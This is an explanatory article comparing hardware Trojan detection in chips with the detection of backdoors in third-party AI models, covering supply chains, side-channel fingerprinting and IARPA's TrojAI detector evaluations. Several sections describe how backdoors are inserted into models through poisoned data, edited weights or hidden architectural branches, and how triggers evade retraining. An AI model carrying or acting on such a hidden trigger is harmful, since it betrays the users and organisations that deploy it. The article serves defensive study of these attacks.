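# What hardware Trojan detection teaches about verifying third-party AI models

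## What chip buyers and model users cannot see

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip that either stays hidden until a rare condition activates it or quietly weakens the chip from the start. A model backdoor, also called an AI Trojan, is behaviour that someone deliberately put into an AI model and that appears only when a chosen signal is present. Both are a concern for organisations that use chips and models made by others.

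Research on hardware Trojans is older than research on backdoors in neural networks. In his 2022 lecture *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans*, the cryptographer Christof Paar traced the start of hardware Trojan research to a 2005 report from the US Department of Defense. He counted 17 publications that used the term "hardware Trojan" or a close equivalent in 2007, and 1,140 in 2021. Work on neural network backdoors began in earnest around 2017 and borrowed much of its vocabulary from the chip researchers.

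The trigger is the rare signal, input or condition that activates a Trojan or backdoor, and the payload is what the Trojan or backdoor then does. Pan and Mishra give a small example in *AI Trojan Attack for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*. An attacker adds three logic gates, elementary circuits that combine ones and zeros, and connects their output to an XOR gate on a wire carrying some result. The XOR gate passes the result on unchanged when the three gates output a zero, and flips it when they output a one. The condition that makes the three gates output a one is the trigger, and flipping the result is the payload. Attackers usually build the trigger from events that seldom coincide, so that the chip works properly in everyday use. Other payloads can leak secrets, slow a system down or stop it.

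IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to detect backdoors in AI models. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives the example of a system that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. A backdoored version could treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The patch is the trigger and the wrong label is the payload. The trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or the mistakes would soon make users suspicious.

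Some hardware Trojans need no trigger. Paar described an altered random-number generator that still produces normal-looking encryption keys but draws them from 2<sup>32</sup> possibilities (about four billion) instead of 2<sup>128</sup>, so an attacker can try them all in seconds.

### How a chip reaches its buyer

Most companies that design chips do not own a factory that could make the most advanced ones. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the investment and know-how that modern production lines require, which a single design firm could not replicate. Several companies are therefore involved in producing and selling a chip. A design house draws up the circuit, often using ready-made blocks licensed from other firms. Software turns the circuit into a layout file, which fixes the shape and position of the transistors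 and the wiring between them. The design house sends this file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry uses the file to make masks, which are stencils that carry the pattern, and then uses the masks to print the chips onto silicon discs called wafers. An assembly firm packages the chips, an equipment maker solders them onto circuit boards, and a distributor or shop sells the product.

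An attacker can step in at any of these points. A licensed block may arrive with extra circuitry. A dishonest employee or corrupted design software may alter the circuit before the layout exists. Someone may change the layout file on its way to the foundry or in the foundry's storage. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to the files is enough for this, because ordinary production then carries the change into the silicon. Someone can also tamper with masks, wafers and finished goods in transit. Once the chip exists, its owner cannot remove the change with an update, as one would with faulty software.

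The German microelectronics institute IHP examined the whole production chain for the BSI, the country's federal office for information security. IHP's report, *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), found that an attacker can damage a product's security or function at every step of production. The institute's researchers hid additional chips on a laptop mainboard, and these were barely noticeable under a microscope or on an X-ray image. The buyer is badly placed to notice such tampering, and so is everyone else in the chain. According to SEMI, the semiconductor industry's trade association, no single company can see the whole chain.

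### How a model reaches its user

A neural network starts as an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turn an input into an output. Its developer collects training data and runs a training process that repeatedly adjusts the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the network responds, until the outputs are good enough. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data. Many downloaders fine-tune the model, which means they change its weights by training it further on their own material, and some of them post the result for others to use. Somebody else may convert the file to a different format or compile it for a particular processor. A company that picks a model from a public repository may therefore get a version that others have changed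 several times since the original developer released it.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes three ways an attacker can insert a backdoor: planting misleading examples in the training data, altering the weights, and adding a hidden branch to the architecture. An attacker can also use conversion or compiling software to add such a branch after training.

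Whether retraining removes a backdoor depends on where the backdoor is. The survey describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of backdoored networks and retrained the networks on clean images. Afterward, a backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time, while a backdoor in the architecture still worked 96.2% of the time because it did not depend on the weights.

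How much the user hands over to the supplier also matters. Pan and Mishra distinguish full outsourcing from partial outsourcing. Under full outsourcing, the user sends training data and a task description to a provider, which builds the model and returns it. The provider sees the data, decides how to build the model, and can even conceal its inner structure. Under partial outsourcing, the user downloads a general-purpose model and retrains it on private data, as is usual with open-weight models. This is harder for an attacker, who can neither see the private data nor predict what the retraining will change.

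### Three meanings of "verified"

A supplier may describe a chip or a model as verified after checks that have little to do with one another. The word can stand for an answer to any of these questions:

- Authenticity: is this the item that the supplier sent?
- Conformity: does the item match a design that the buyer trusts?
- Absence of hidden behaviour: does the item do anything, under any condition, that it should not do?

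Authenticity is the easiest to check. For a downloaded model, a matching checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, is good evidence that the user has the same file the publisher posted. Some hardware contains a secret key that can prove a device's origin. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency, use this method, and in October 2026 it failed in two ways. According to *Ledger Confirms Hardware Wallet Tampering Amid $86M Crypto Theft Reports* (Ofonagoro, 2026), implants that researchers found in Ledger wallets could bypass the authenticity checks, so an altered device could pass as genuine. Another wallet maker, Keystone, had the key itself stolen. According to *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (The Hacker News, 2026), anyone holding that key could build counterfeits that pass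 the company's online check.

Even a working authenticity check shows only where an item came from. If a publisher trained a backdoor into a model, the checksum will still match.

Checking conformity requires a golden reference, which is a chip, design file or model that the buyer trusts to be clean and can compare with the suspect one. For a chip, the layout file can be the reference. The check is only as reliable as the reference, because a chip that follows its layout exactly will also reproduce any Trojan in the layout.

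Of the three, buyers care about the absence of hidden behaviour, which is by far the hardest to establish. Pan and Mishra note that simulating a chip's design may not expose a Trojan, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the chip's complexity. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, reports that standard detection methods identify only hardware Trojans that are already known, and that there is no established formal process for ensuring trustworthy hardware across the supply chain. Much of the published work on chips instead covers conformity to the design, which is a reasonable substitute as long as the design itself is clean.

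### Whom the buyer distrusts

That condition is part of what security researchers call a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what they can do. Chip researchers usually trust the design and distrust the factory. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner and colleagues (2023) assume that the layout has no backdoors. The main dangers are then outsourced manufacturing and transport, and comparing the finished chip with the layout is an obvious check.

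Dorschel and colleagues make the same assumption and state that it excludes untrustworthy employees at the design house, subverted design software and malicious licensed blocks. They write that no practical defence is feasible against a foundry that could do anything, so they consider only an attacker who swaps one standard component for another from the same library. These restrictions are sensible for an experiment, but a buyer who reads that a method caught every Trojan in a test should know that the test left out several ways of inserting one. Some buyers reduce the remaining risk by using only accredited foundries.

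The user of a third-party model may have to suspect the developer who made it. In both of Pan and Mishra's arrangements the attacker supplies the model, whereas in the chip studies the designer is the victim. The user also has no equivalent of the layout file. A developer can write down the architecture and a reviewer can read it, though not very reliably. In a user study by Langford and colleagues that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. Most of what a model does, however, depends on its weights, which come from training and are not designed one by one. Even an honest developer has no document that sets out what each of several billion weights should be and why, so a user who wants to test conformity has to find another version of the model to trust, such as the original release behind a fine-tuned copy.

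Chip security research also considers makers who can't be trusted, although less of it deals with this case. Paar says a Trojan can come from the manufacturer itself, as well as from hostile licensed blocks, tampering at the factory or interception during shipment. His historical example is the C-52, a cipher machine that the Swiss company Crypto AG sold during the Cold War. Paar said there are strong indications that someone had artificially weakened it, and allegations that the company cooperated with intelligence services. Customers would have learned little by comparing their C-52 with the maker's drawings, because the drawings could have included the same weakness.

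### Incidents outside the laboratory

Paar said in 2022 that there were no hardware Trojans, in the strict sense, in the wild, and that every example came from academia. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a good Trojan escapes detection and few buyers have the means to look for one.

Researchers have reported backdoors in commercial chips. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods announced what they called the "first real-world detection of a backdoor" in a microchip. Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* reports their conclusion that it allowed someone to reprogram supposedly secure memory. The manufacturer, Microsemi, said it had been unable to confirm or deny the claim. The FM11RF08S, a contactless-card chip that a Chinese manufacturer released in 2020, also contains a hardware backdoor. Anyone who knows its key and has a few minutes' access to a card can compromise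 all the keys that users have set on it. Both backdoors look like access routes in the product's own design, and neither is a known case of a foundry altering a customer's layout, the attack that most chip research addresses.

The most famous allegation came in October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had placed tiny spy chips on server circuit boards made by the US company Supermicro. The report, as quoted by HSToday, cited an official who said the operation had reached almost 30 companies, and three senior Apple insiders who said Apple had found malicious chips in the summer of 2015. Apple replied that it had never found any such chips. Supermicro (2018) said the same, and added that no customer had ever reported finding any. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies'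 statements, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*.

That December Nardello & Co., an investigations firm hired by Supermicro, reported that it had found no evidence of malicious hardware. It had tested samples of boards in current production and of the versions sold to Apple and Amazon (MacRumors, 2018). Tests on samples, paid for by the accused company, cannot prove that no altered board ever existed, but Bloomberg has never produced one. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and returned to the story more than two years later. AppleInsider's *SuperMicro server spy chip story returns, with no more proof than before* found nothing in the new article to corroborate the old one. The claim remains unproven, so it would be a mistake to count it as a known hardware Trojan.

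Physical evidence supports the Ledger case of 2026. Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, cites estimates by the research company Bitquery that thieves took around $102 million in cryptocurrency from about 315 accounts connected to compromised wallets, all sold by CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller in Malaysia. Onchain Diary's *The Ledger Supply-Chain Hack* distinguishes these estimates from what Ledger has confirmed: an unauthorised implant in one affected device, and thefts from owners who had bought through CryptoBilis. A buyer in Germany told Zetter of implants in two wallets from a large electronics chain. In a second article, *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants* (2026), Zetter reports that the hardware specialist Joe Grand found implants in two devices from Trezor, Ledger's main competitor. Trezor said it had no evidence of any compromise.

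These implants were added to finished devices, not built into a chip, so they do not contradict Paar's statement. They do show that criminals will attack a hardware supply chain for money, and that buying from an authorised seller did not protect the victims. Ledger suggested that resellers might have bought stock from illegitimate sources or resold returned wallets.

For models, the published cases are mostly demonstrations and suspicions. Childress and colleagues list a hijacked software dependency in test versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch in December 2022, and malware in models on the sharing site Hugging Face in February 2024. Both were attacks on the AI supply chain, but they used conventional malware rather than behaviour a model had learned. The survey also reports that a scanner from the security company Protect AI examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face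 and raised about 352,000 findings of unsafe or suspicious content across 51,700 models. Some of the findings were structures that resemble architectural backdoors. As of 2025, however, no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them in practice, and Childress and colleagues class them as suspicious rather than as confirmed exploits. In October 2026 Schneier, in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, passed on a warning that any open-weight model whose weights someone has edited can carry a backdoor. He also passed on a demonstration in which such a model behaved normally until its trigger appeared.

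## Comparing the power use of chips: the 2007 fingerprinting experiment

A buyer who distrusts the foundry can take a delivered chip apart and compare every layer with the layout. This is slow and expensive, and it destroys the chip, so the buyer can't use any chip checked this way. In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), Agrawal, Baktir, Karakoyunlu, Rohatgi and Sunar proposed taking apart only a few chips and using the results to check the rest of the batch. Their method relies on a side channel, a physical by-product of computation, such as power use, heat or delay, that reveals what a chip is doing. A chip with extra circuitry should draw slightly more power than a clean one running the same task.

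UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, gives a formula for the power a chip draws:

*P* = (½*CV*² + *QV*) · *f* · *N* + *I*<sub>leak</sub> · *V*

*V* is the supply voltage, *C* is the electrical capacitance that the gates have to charge, *Q* is the charge that slips through each time a gate switches, *f* is the clock frequency and *N* is the amount of switching. *I*<sub>leak</sub> is the current that leaks through transistors even when they are idle. The term containing *I*<sub>leak</sub> is static power, and the rest is dynamic power. A dormant Trojan adds to the static power because its gates leak. It usually adds to the dynamic power too, because the gates of its trigger respond to signals elsewhere on the chip. Only dynamic power depends on *f*, so a tester can speed up the clock to increase the dynamic share of the total,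 or slow it down to increase the static share. Power measurements will miss Trojans that add almost nothing to either.

### From a few chips to a fingerprint

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a few chips from the batch, run the same inputs through each one many times, and record how much power it draws from moment to moment. Such a recording is called a trace.
2. Take these chips apart layer by layer and compare X-ray scans of the layers with the original masks. If everything matches, the chips were clean, and their traces can serve as the golden reference.
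3. Calculate from the traces how an honest chip behaves on average and how much honest chips differ from one another. This is the fingerprint.
4. Run the same inputs through the remaining chips and flag any chip whose trace departs from the fingerprint by more than honest chips do.

The inputs have to exercise most of the chip's functions, or part of a Trojan may never switch during the test. But there can't be so many inputs that testing a batch takes too long.

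Step 4 is difficult because honest chips also differ. A factory cannot make two transistors exactly alike, and the small physical differences between honest chips of the same design are known as process variation. The trace of chip *i* on run *j* is therefore a sum of several signals:

trace<sub>*ij*</sub>(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) + *m*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*t*) + *τ*(*t*)

The normal signal *s* is the same for every chip of the design. The process variation *p*<sub>*i*</sub> differs from chip to chip but is constant across runs of the same chip. The measurement noise *m*<sub>*ij*</sub> changes on every run. The last term, *τ*, is the Trojan's contribution, which is zero for a clean chip.

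Averaging 100 runs of the same chip reduces random measurement noise by a factor of ten, and more runs reduce it further. Averaging doesn't reduce *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is identical in every run. The remaining task is to distinguish *τ* from *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and *τ* is usually far smaller.

### Looking where honest chips agree

Agrawal and colleagues separated the two with the Karhunen–Loève expansion, a standard signal-processing technique closely related to principal component analysis. As an invented example, suppose a trace has only two readings, and each honest chip deviates from the average by the same amount in both. One honest chip might deviate by +3 and another by −2. A Trojan adds 0.5 to the second reading only. That is too small to notice in the second reading alone, because honest chips differ from one another by much more. But subtracting the first reading from the second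 gives 0 for every honest chip and 0.5 for the chip with the Trojan.

A real trace has thousands of readings, and no one knows in advance which combinations will stay constant. The tester uses the expansion to find them from the honest traces. The tester subtracts the average trace from each honest trace and calculates the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of readings varies together. Each eigenvector *v*<sub>*k*</sub> of this matrix is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of readings, and its eigenvalue *λ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the variance of honest chips along it. In the example, the sum of the two readings has a large eigenvalue, and the difference between them has an eigenvalue of zero.

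The tester then projects a suspect trace onto each direction. A Trojan-free chip's projection is within a few multiples of √*λ*<sub>*k*</sub> of the average. A Trojan shifts the projection by *τ* · *v*<sub>*k*</sub>, the part of its signal that lies along that direction. Where √*λ*<sub>*k*</sub> is tiny, this shift can be many times larger than the normal spread, even if the Trojan's signal is much smaller than the process variation in the whole trace.

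This method works only if the Trojan's signal has some component in the directions where ordinary chips vary little. If a Trojan raised power use in the same pattern as ordinary process variation, the infected chip would look like an ordinary one. The method also depends on how many chips are destroyed. Ten chips can show variation in at most nine directions, so finding none in the others may only mean that the sample was small.

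### What the simulations found

Agrawal and colleagues simulated all the chips in this experiment, so they did not take any apart. They used software to estimate the power use of circuits for RSA, a widely used encryption method, with and without added Trojans. These were a 16-bit counter that would go off after a certain time and two comparators that would go off when certain signals took a chosen value. The Trojans occupied between 0.01% and 1.4% of the area of the main circuit. To imitate process variation, the researchers randomly altered the properties of the simulated components by up to ±2%, ±5% or ±7.5%.

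Jin and Makris write in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* that simply comparing the traces was not enough, because the Trojans' power use was insignificant compared with the whole chip's. The Karhunen–Loève expansion worked much better. According to the UNM slides, the experiment detected Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the chip, or 0.1% to 0.01% of its size.

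That figure does not hold at every level of process variation. Jin and Makris judged that the method is useful when the Trojan is relatively large and the variation relatively low, and that small Trojans could escape it when variation reached ±7.5%. Dupuis, Di Natale and colleagues (2014), in *On the Effectiveness of Hardware Trojan Horse Detection via Side-Channel Analysis*, likewise concluded from the simulations that variation masks the effect of small Trojans. A buyer therefore can't assume that the method finds a 0.01% Trojan under ordinary factory conditions.

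Those conditions have become harder. According to figures cited by Dupuis and colleagues, the standard deviation of the threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on, rose from 4.7% in the 250-nanometre generation of chips to 16% in the 45-nanometre generation. These figures suggest that the chips simulated in 2007 were more alike than many real ones, although the ±7.5% used then was a limit on altered component properties, not a standard deviation of threshold voltage.

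Dupuis and colleagues also doubted that simulations of this type could predict such small effects. The 2007 team had inserted its Trojans into an early description of the circuit and estimated power from a list of connected gates, before any software had decided where the gates and wires would go. A foundry would have to add a Trojan to the finished layout. To test how much this mattered, Dupuis and colleagues took circuits with Trojans from Trust-Hub, a public collection, and simulated them at several stages of design. In one circuit, the Trojan added 27 cells (1.25%), yet the simulations predicted that dynamic power would fall by between 0.41% and 16.3%, depending on the stage. Extra gates do not reduce power use, but when the software arranged the infected circuit from scratch, it could produce a quite different layout, and the difference between layouts could swamp the Trojan's effect.

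Jin and Makris had already tried a different side channel in 2008: delay, the time a signal takes to travel along a path through the chip. A small Trojan is hard to see in a chip's total power use, but it may noticeably slow one of the chip's thousands of separate paths. The procedure was otherwise similar to that of Agrawal and colleagues, and also involved destroying some chips to confirm that they were clean. In simulations of an encryption circuit with ±7.5% variation, Jin and Makris compared 990 clean chips with 800 infected ones, using 10,432 delays per chip. They detected every Trojan that altered a signal, although these Trojans took up only 0.13% of the area. Size is a poor guide to how easily a test will find a Trojan, since a counter almost six times as large, which only read a signal without changing it, was harder to detect. Jin and Makris concluded that the method needed more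 work for Trojans of that type.

### Measurements on real hardware

Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine (2017) point out in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification* that the 2007 simulations also left out measurement noise. Agrawal and colleagues had argued that averaging removes the noise, but only a laboratory test could show how well this works.

One of the larger early tests used 45 real chips from IBM's 65-nanometre production line. Aarestad and colleagues published this work in 2010, and the UNM slides describe it. They measured static current at four points on each chip and compared the points in pairs. The chips contained no actual Trojans, so the researchers imitated them by switching on a small extra current, from 8 to 62 microamperes, at chosen places. They counted an imitation Trojan as detected if any pair of currents fell more than three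 standard deviations from the line that clean chips followed. Much of the spread among clean chips came from differences in their power wiring and in the electrical connections to the tester. When the researchers corrected for these differences with calibration circuits, they detected more of the imitation Trojans. The clean reference came from the same chips with the extra current switched off, but a buyer cannot get such a reference from a suspect chip.

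Many other tests used FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can configure after manufacture. An experimenter can load a clean design onto an FPGA, measure it, and then load an infected version onto the same chip. Lecomte and colleagues used this method to compare the effect of a Trojan with the effect of process variation. They filled part of an FPGA with 60 ring oscillators, loops of gates that switch back and forth at a speed that depends on the local supply voltage. One cycle took about 6,700 picoseconds. They placed a circuit around one oscillator to stand in for a Trojan.

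When this circuit was active, it lengthened the cycles by less than 10 picoseconds. Process variation produced differences of more than 500 picoseconds between two boards and more than 200 within a single board. The circuit's presence, even while it was idle, had a larger effect of about 150 picoseconds at the nearest oscillator and about 20 elsewhere. Because the effect was strongest near the circuit, there is reason to spread sensors across the chip rather than rely on its total power use. Lecomte and colleagues report that their full method, which uses such sensors, worked on a set of 24 boards. However, the designer has to include the sensors before manufacture, so the method doesn't work on chips that someone else designed without them.

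The earlier experiments that Lecomte and colleagues review gave mixed results. Lamech and colleagues found that ring oscillators had difficulty detecting very small Trojans. Zhang and Tehranipoor distinguished infected from genuine FPGAs with an array of oscillators and an oscilloscope, but a later version on a custom-made chip only partly confirmed this, possibly because a small built-in counter measured the oscillations less accurately than the oscilloscope. Soll and colleagues mapped the electromagnetic field close to the chip and concluded that it would be hard to detect every Trojan. Balasch and colleagues interpreted such signals more efficiently and could detect very small Trojans, as long as they controlled the temperature carefully.

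In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (2019), Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues looked for a stronger signal by transmitting radio waves at the chip and measuring the reflection, which changes as transistors switch and alter the chip's electrical impedance. Their physical measurements confirmed that this method can reveal dormant Trojans without opening the chip. Together, the hardware results support the principle behind the 2007 experiment, but success depended on sensor position, instrument precision and even room temperature, none of which the original simulations included.

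### When there is no clean chip

All of the fingerprints described so far need a golden reference, which a buyer may have no way of getting. Li, Davoodi and Tehranipoor, in *A Sensor-Assisted Self-Authentication Framework for Hardware Trojan Detection*, note that if somebody altered the layout file or the masks, every chip in the batch contains the Trojan. A chip that has passed very thorough tests can't safely serve as the reference either, because it may contain a Trojan that the tests didn't trigger. *LASCA*, a later proposal based on delays, adds that having a trusted factory make a few reference chips usually costs too much, and that those chips would be of little use anyway because each foundry's production process is different.

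If every chip is infected, the destructive step in the 2007 procedure should still reveal the Trojan, provided that the layout used for comparison is clean. The fingerprint is most valuable when an attacker has altered only some of the chips, but researchers disagree about how likely that is. In *Self-Referencing*, Du, Narasimhan and colleagues cite this possibility as a reason destructive tests are insufficient, since the attacker may infect a small subset of the chips and the buyer may destroy only clean ones. Lecomte and colleagues consider the infection of a single device unrealistic, given how factories make chips, and they test whole production lots. If they are right, opening a few chips from each lot would be enough to find the Trojan, and fingerprinting would mainly save the buyer from doing so for every new lot.

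### Comparing a chip with itself

Du and colleagues presented their own answer at CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware, in 2010. Their method compares different regions of the same chip. The tester chooses inputs that keep one region busy and the others as quiet as possible, measures the current, and repeats this for each region. For regions *i* and *j* with currents *I*<sub>*i*</sub> and *I*<sub>*j*</sub>, the tester calculates the relative difference:

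*S*<sub>*ij*</sub> = (*I*<sub>*i*</sub> − *I*<sub>*j*</sub>) / *I*<sub>*i*</sub>

Suppose one region draws 100 units of current and another draws 80, so *S* is 0.2. In a chip that draws 10% more current throughout, the regions draw 110 and 88, and *S* is still 0.2. A Trojan that adds 2 units to the first region's original 100 raises *S* to about 0.216. In general, if the current in a region is roughly *a* · *n*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of switching gates and *a* depends on the individual chip, then *a* cancels and *S*<sub>*ij*</sub> becomes (*n*<sub>*i*</sub> − *n*<sub>*j*</sub>) / *n*<sub>*i*</sub>. Random differences between individual transistors also largely average out, and 50 switching gates were enough for this in the simulations. Gradual changes from one side of a chip to the other do not cancel completely.

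Du and colleagues tested the method in simulations with Trojans smaller than 0.01% of the circuit and threshold voltages that varied by up to ±20%. In an arithmetic unit, they detected 94.1% of infected chips and wrongly flagged 0.9% of clean ones. In a digital filter, they detected 93.4% and wrongly flagged 2.28%. These are good results under much harsher conditions than those of 2007, but even a low rate of false positives (clean items flagged as suspect) can be a burden. If ten chips in a batch of 100,000 were infected, the rates for the arithmetic unit would give about nine correct alarms and 900 false ones.

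The researchers also tried the method on ten FPGAs carrying a small processor, two of which contained a Trojan that took up 0.08% of the area. The test identified both and located the Trojan in the right part of the processor. The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, because the researchers set the threshold using all eight clean chips, including the two they then tested as clean examples. Their use of clean chips also shows that self-referencing does not entirely remove the need for a golden reference. The tester still has to know, from clean chips or extensive simulation, what the ratios should be and how far they normally stray.

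### Replacing the clean chip with a prediction

In 2012, Li and colleagues proposed building the reference into the design. Their sensors are copies of short sequences of gates that occur often in the circuit, placed near the originals so that process variation affects both in the same way. The measured delay of a sensor helps predict a range for the delay of a longer path. If the actual delay is outside that range, there is a Trojan in the path or in the sensor. In simulations of ten standard circuits, the detection rate for Trojans in the design was 50% to 85% with the sensors and 48% to 75% without them. This gain is modest given that the sensors increased the circuit's area by 10% to 15%.

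Process control monitors, the small test structures that a foundry already places on the chip or between chips on a wafer to check production, can serve as a reference. In *Hardware Trojan detection through golden chip-free statistical side-channel fingerprinting* (2014), Liu, Huang and Makris combined measurements from these monitors with a trusted simulation of the clean design. The simulation predicts how clean chips should behave under different production conditions, and the monitors indicate which conditions applied. They then used statistics to estimate the boundary of the region where clean chips should fall. In tests using measurements from two infected versions of a real wireless encryption chip, this boundary was almost as effective as one learned from golden chips.

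This is stronger evidence than simulation alone, though it comes from a single design. The buyer now has to trust that the simulation models process variation accurately, which Dupuis and colleagues doubted in the same year, calling references obtained from simulation unrealistic. The buyer also has to trust the monitors, which come from the same foundry the buyer suspects. *LASCA* later used a related method, correcting a design's predicted delays with machine learning so that they could replace a golden chip as the reference.

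Researchers are still working on the problem. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Manufactured Chips without Reference* (2025), by Tahghigh and Salmani, uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a set of measurements as several overlapping clusters. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) applies similar clustering to electromagnetic signals and looks for anomalies among the clusters. It reports that most electromagnetic methods still rely on golden data or on examples already labelled as clean or infected. Trojans without a trigger need separate methods because they are always active, which leaves no inactive state for comparison. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) and *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026) address these Trojans.

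Machine learning now does much of the statistical work that Agrawal and colleagues did with the Karhunen–Loève expansion. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes screening deliveries with a model trained only on the power traces of harmless devices. This requires no examples of attacks, but somebody still has to supply devices known to be harmless. *PATCH-FFT* (2026) looks for dormant Trojans in the frequencies that make up a signal. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) uses a network suited to noisy, irregularly sampled traces to tell clean chips from those with a dormant or an active Trojan. An active Trojan changes power use markedly, but process variation can still hide the faint effect that a dormant one may have.

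## Searching finished weights for Trojans: the TrojAI programme

A chip buyer has to infer what is inside a chip from side effects such as its power use, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read every weight exactly. But the downloader has no list of what the weights should be. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, tested whether software could find backdoors under these conditions. According to its web page, *TrojAI*, the programme aimed to detect Trojans in finished models before anyone deployed them. The results are in its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues.

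The programme addressed the case of an organisation that receives a model from an outside supplier. The detection software had the model and usually a few clean example inputs, but no access to the training data or training process.

### How the tests worked

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and three other institutions built the tests. Research teams led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International developed the detectors. Over more than two dozen rounds, the testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones covered text, object detection, malware detection, agents that learn by trial and error, and finally large language models. The models ranged in size from a few layers to nine billion weights.

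NIST divided the models in most rounds into three sets. It published the training set so teams could study clean and poisoned examples. It kept the test set on its own machines, and each team could submit a detector to run on it about every twelve hours. NIST also kept a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. The detectors ran with no network connection and no involvement from their developers, so teams could not inspect the secret models by hand.

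The clean models needed as much care as the poisoned ones, because a badly trained classifier makes consistent mistakes that can look like a backdoor. Even a good classifier can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a clean model err. NIST therefore tried to make all the models accurate and reasonably resistant to such inputs, but false positives remained a problem throughout the programme.

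All the backdoors in the test models were in the weights. Reese and colleagues left out architectural backdoors because they consider it fairly straightforward to compare a model's architecture with published designs. The user study in which most professional reviewers overlooked an added branch suggests the comparison is harder than they think. A buyer who used a TrojAI detector would still need to check the architecture separately.

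### Two ways to score a detector

A detector gave each model a probability *p* of containing a Trojan. At first, the main score was cross-entropy, which measures how far such probabilities are from the truth:

loss = −ln(*p*) for a poisoned model, and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one

The final score is the average over all models, and lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.693, and the target in the early rounds was about half of that, 0.345. An output of 0.9 scores 0.105 if the model is poisoned and 2.303 if it is clean. An output of 0.99 for a clean model scores 4.605, and the penalty grows without limit as a wrong output approaches certainty.

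The teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers and spent much of their time adjusting probabilities instead of improving detection. An August 2020 entry from Indiana University had a loss of 6.19, far worse than guessing, although it was moderately good at telling poisoned models from clean ones.

The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. The tester moves the alarm threshold from strict to lenient and plots the share of poisoned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged. ROC-AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two poisoned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing each poisoned model with each clean one gives four pairs.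 The poisoned model scores higher in three of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

This is a fairer measure of a method, but a buyer still has to choose a threshold, and ROC-AUC doesn't show how many false alarms to expect at that threshold. Half of the TrojAI models were poisoned. If backdoors are much rarer among the models a buyer examines, most alarms could be false even with a high ROC-AUC, as in the example of ten infected chips in a batch of 100,000.

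### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor without running the model. ICSI's version computes each layer's singular values and simple statistics on its weights, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. A classifier then learns from models labelled clean or poisoned which combinations of these numbers go with a backdoor.

The weights of a layer form a matrix, which turns one list of numbers into another. The matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches inputs in a set of perpendicular directions. For example, a matrix with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the first number and leaves the second unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. A backdoor may change a layer's singular values by making the layer respond unusually strongly to something that ordinary inputs seldom contain.

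Singular values also don't depend on the order of the neurons in a layer. Anyone can swap two neurons, together with their connections, without changing what the network does, but a direct comparison of weights would then match up the wrong neurons. Swapping the two rows in the example gives (0, 1) and (3, 0), and the singular values are still 3 and 1.

ICSI's method achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in two malware rounds, 0.99 and 0.95 in two rounds with navigation agents, and 0.95 in a round with models that answered questions about a text, but only 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in a third malware round. It was usually fast, taking about ten minutes for all the models in the first malware round. Object detection took 34 hours because the method calculated many more features.

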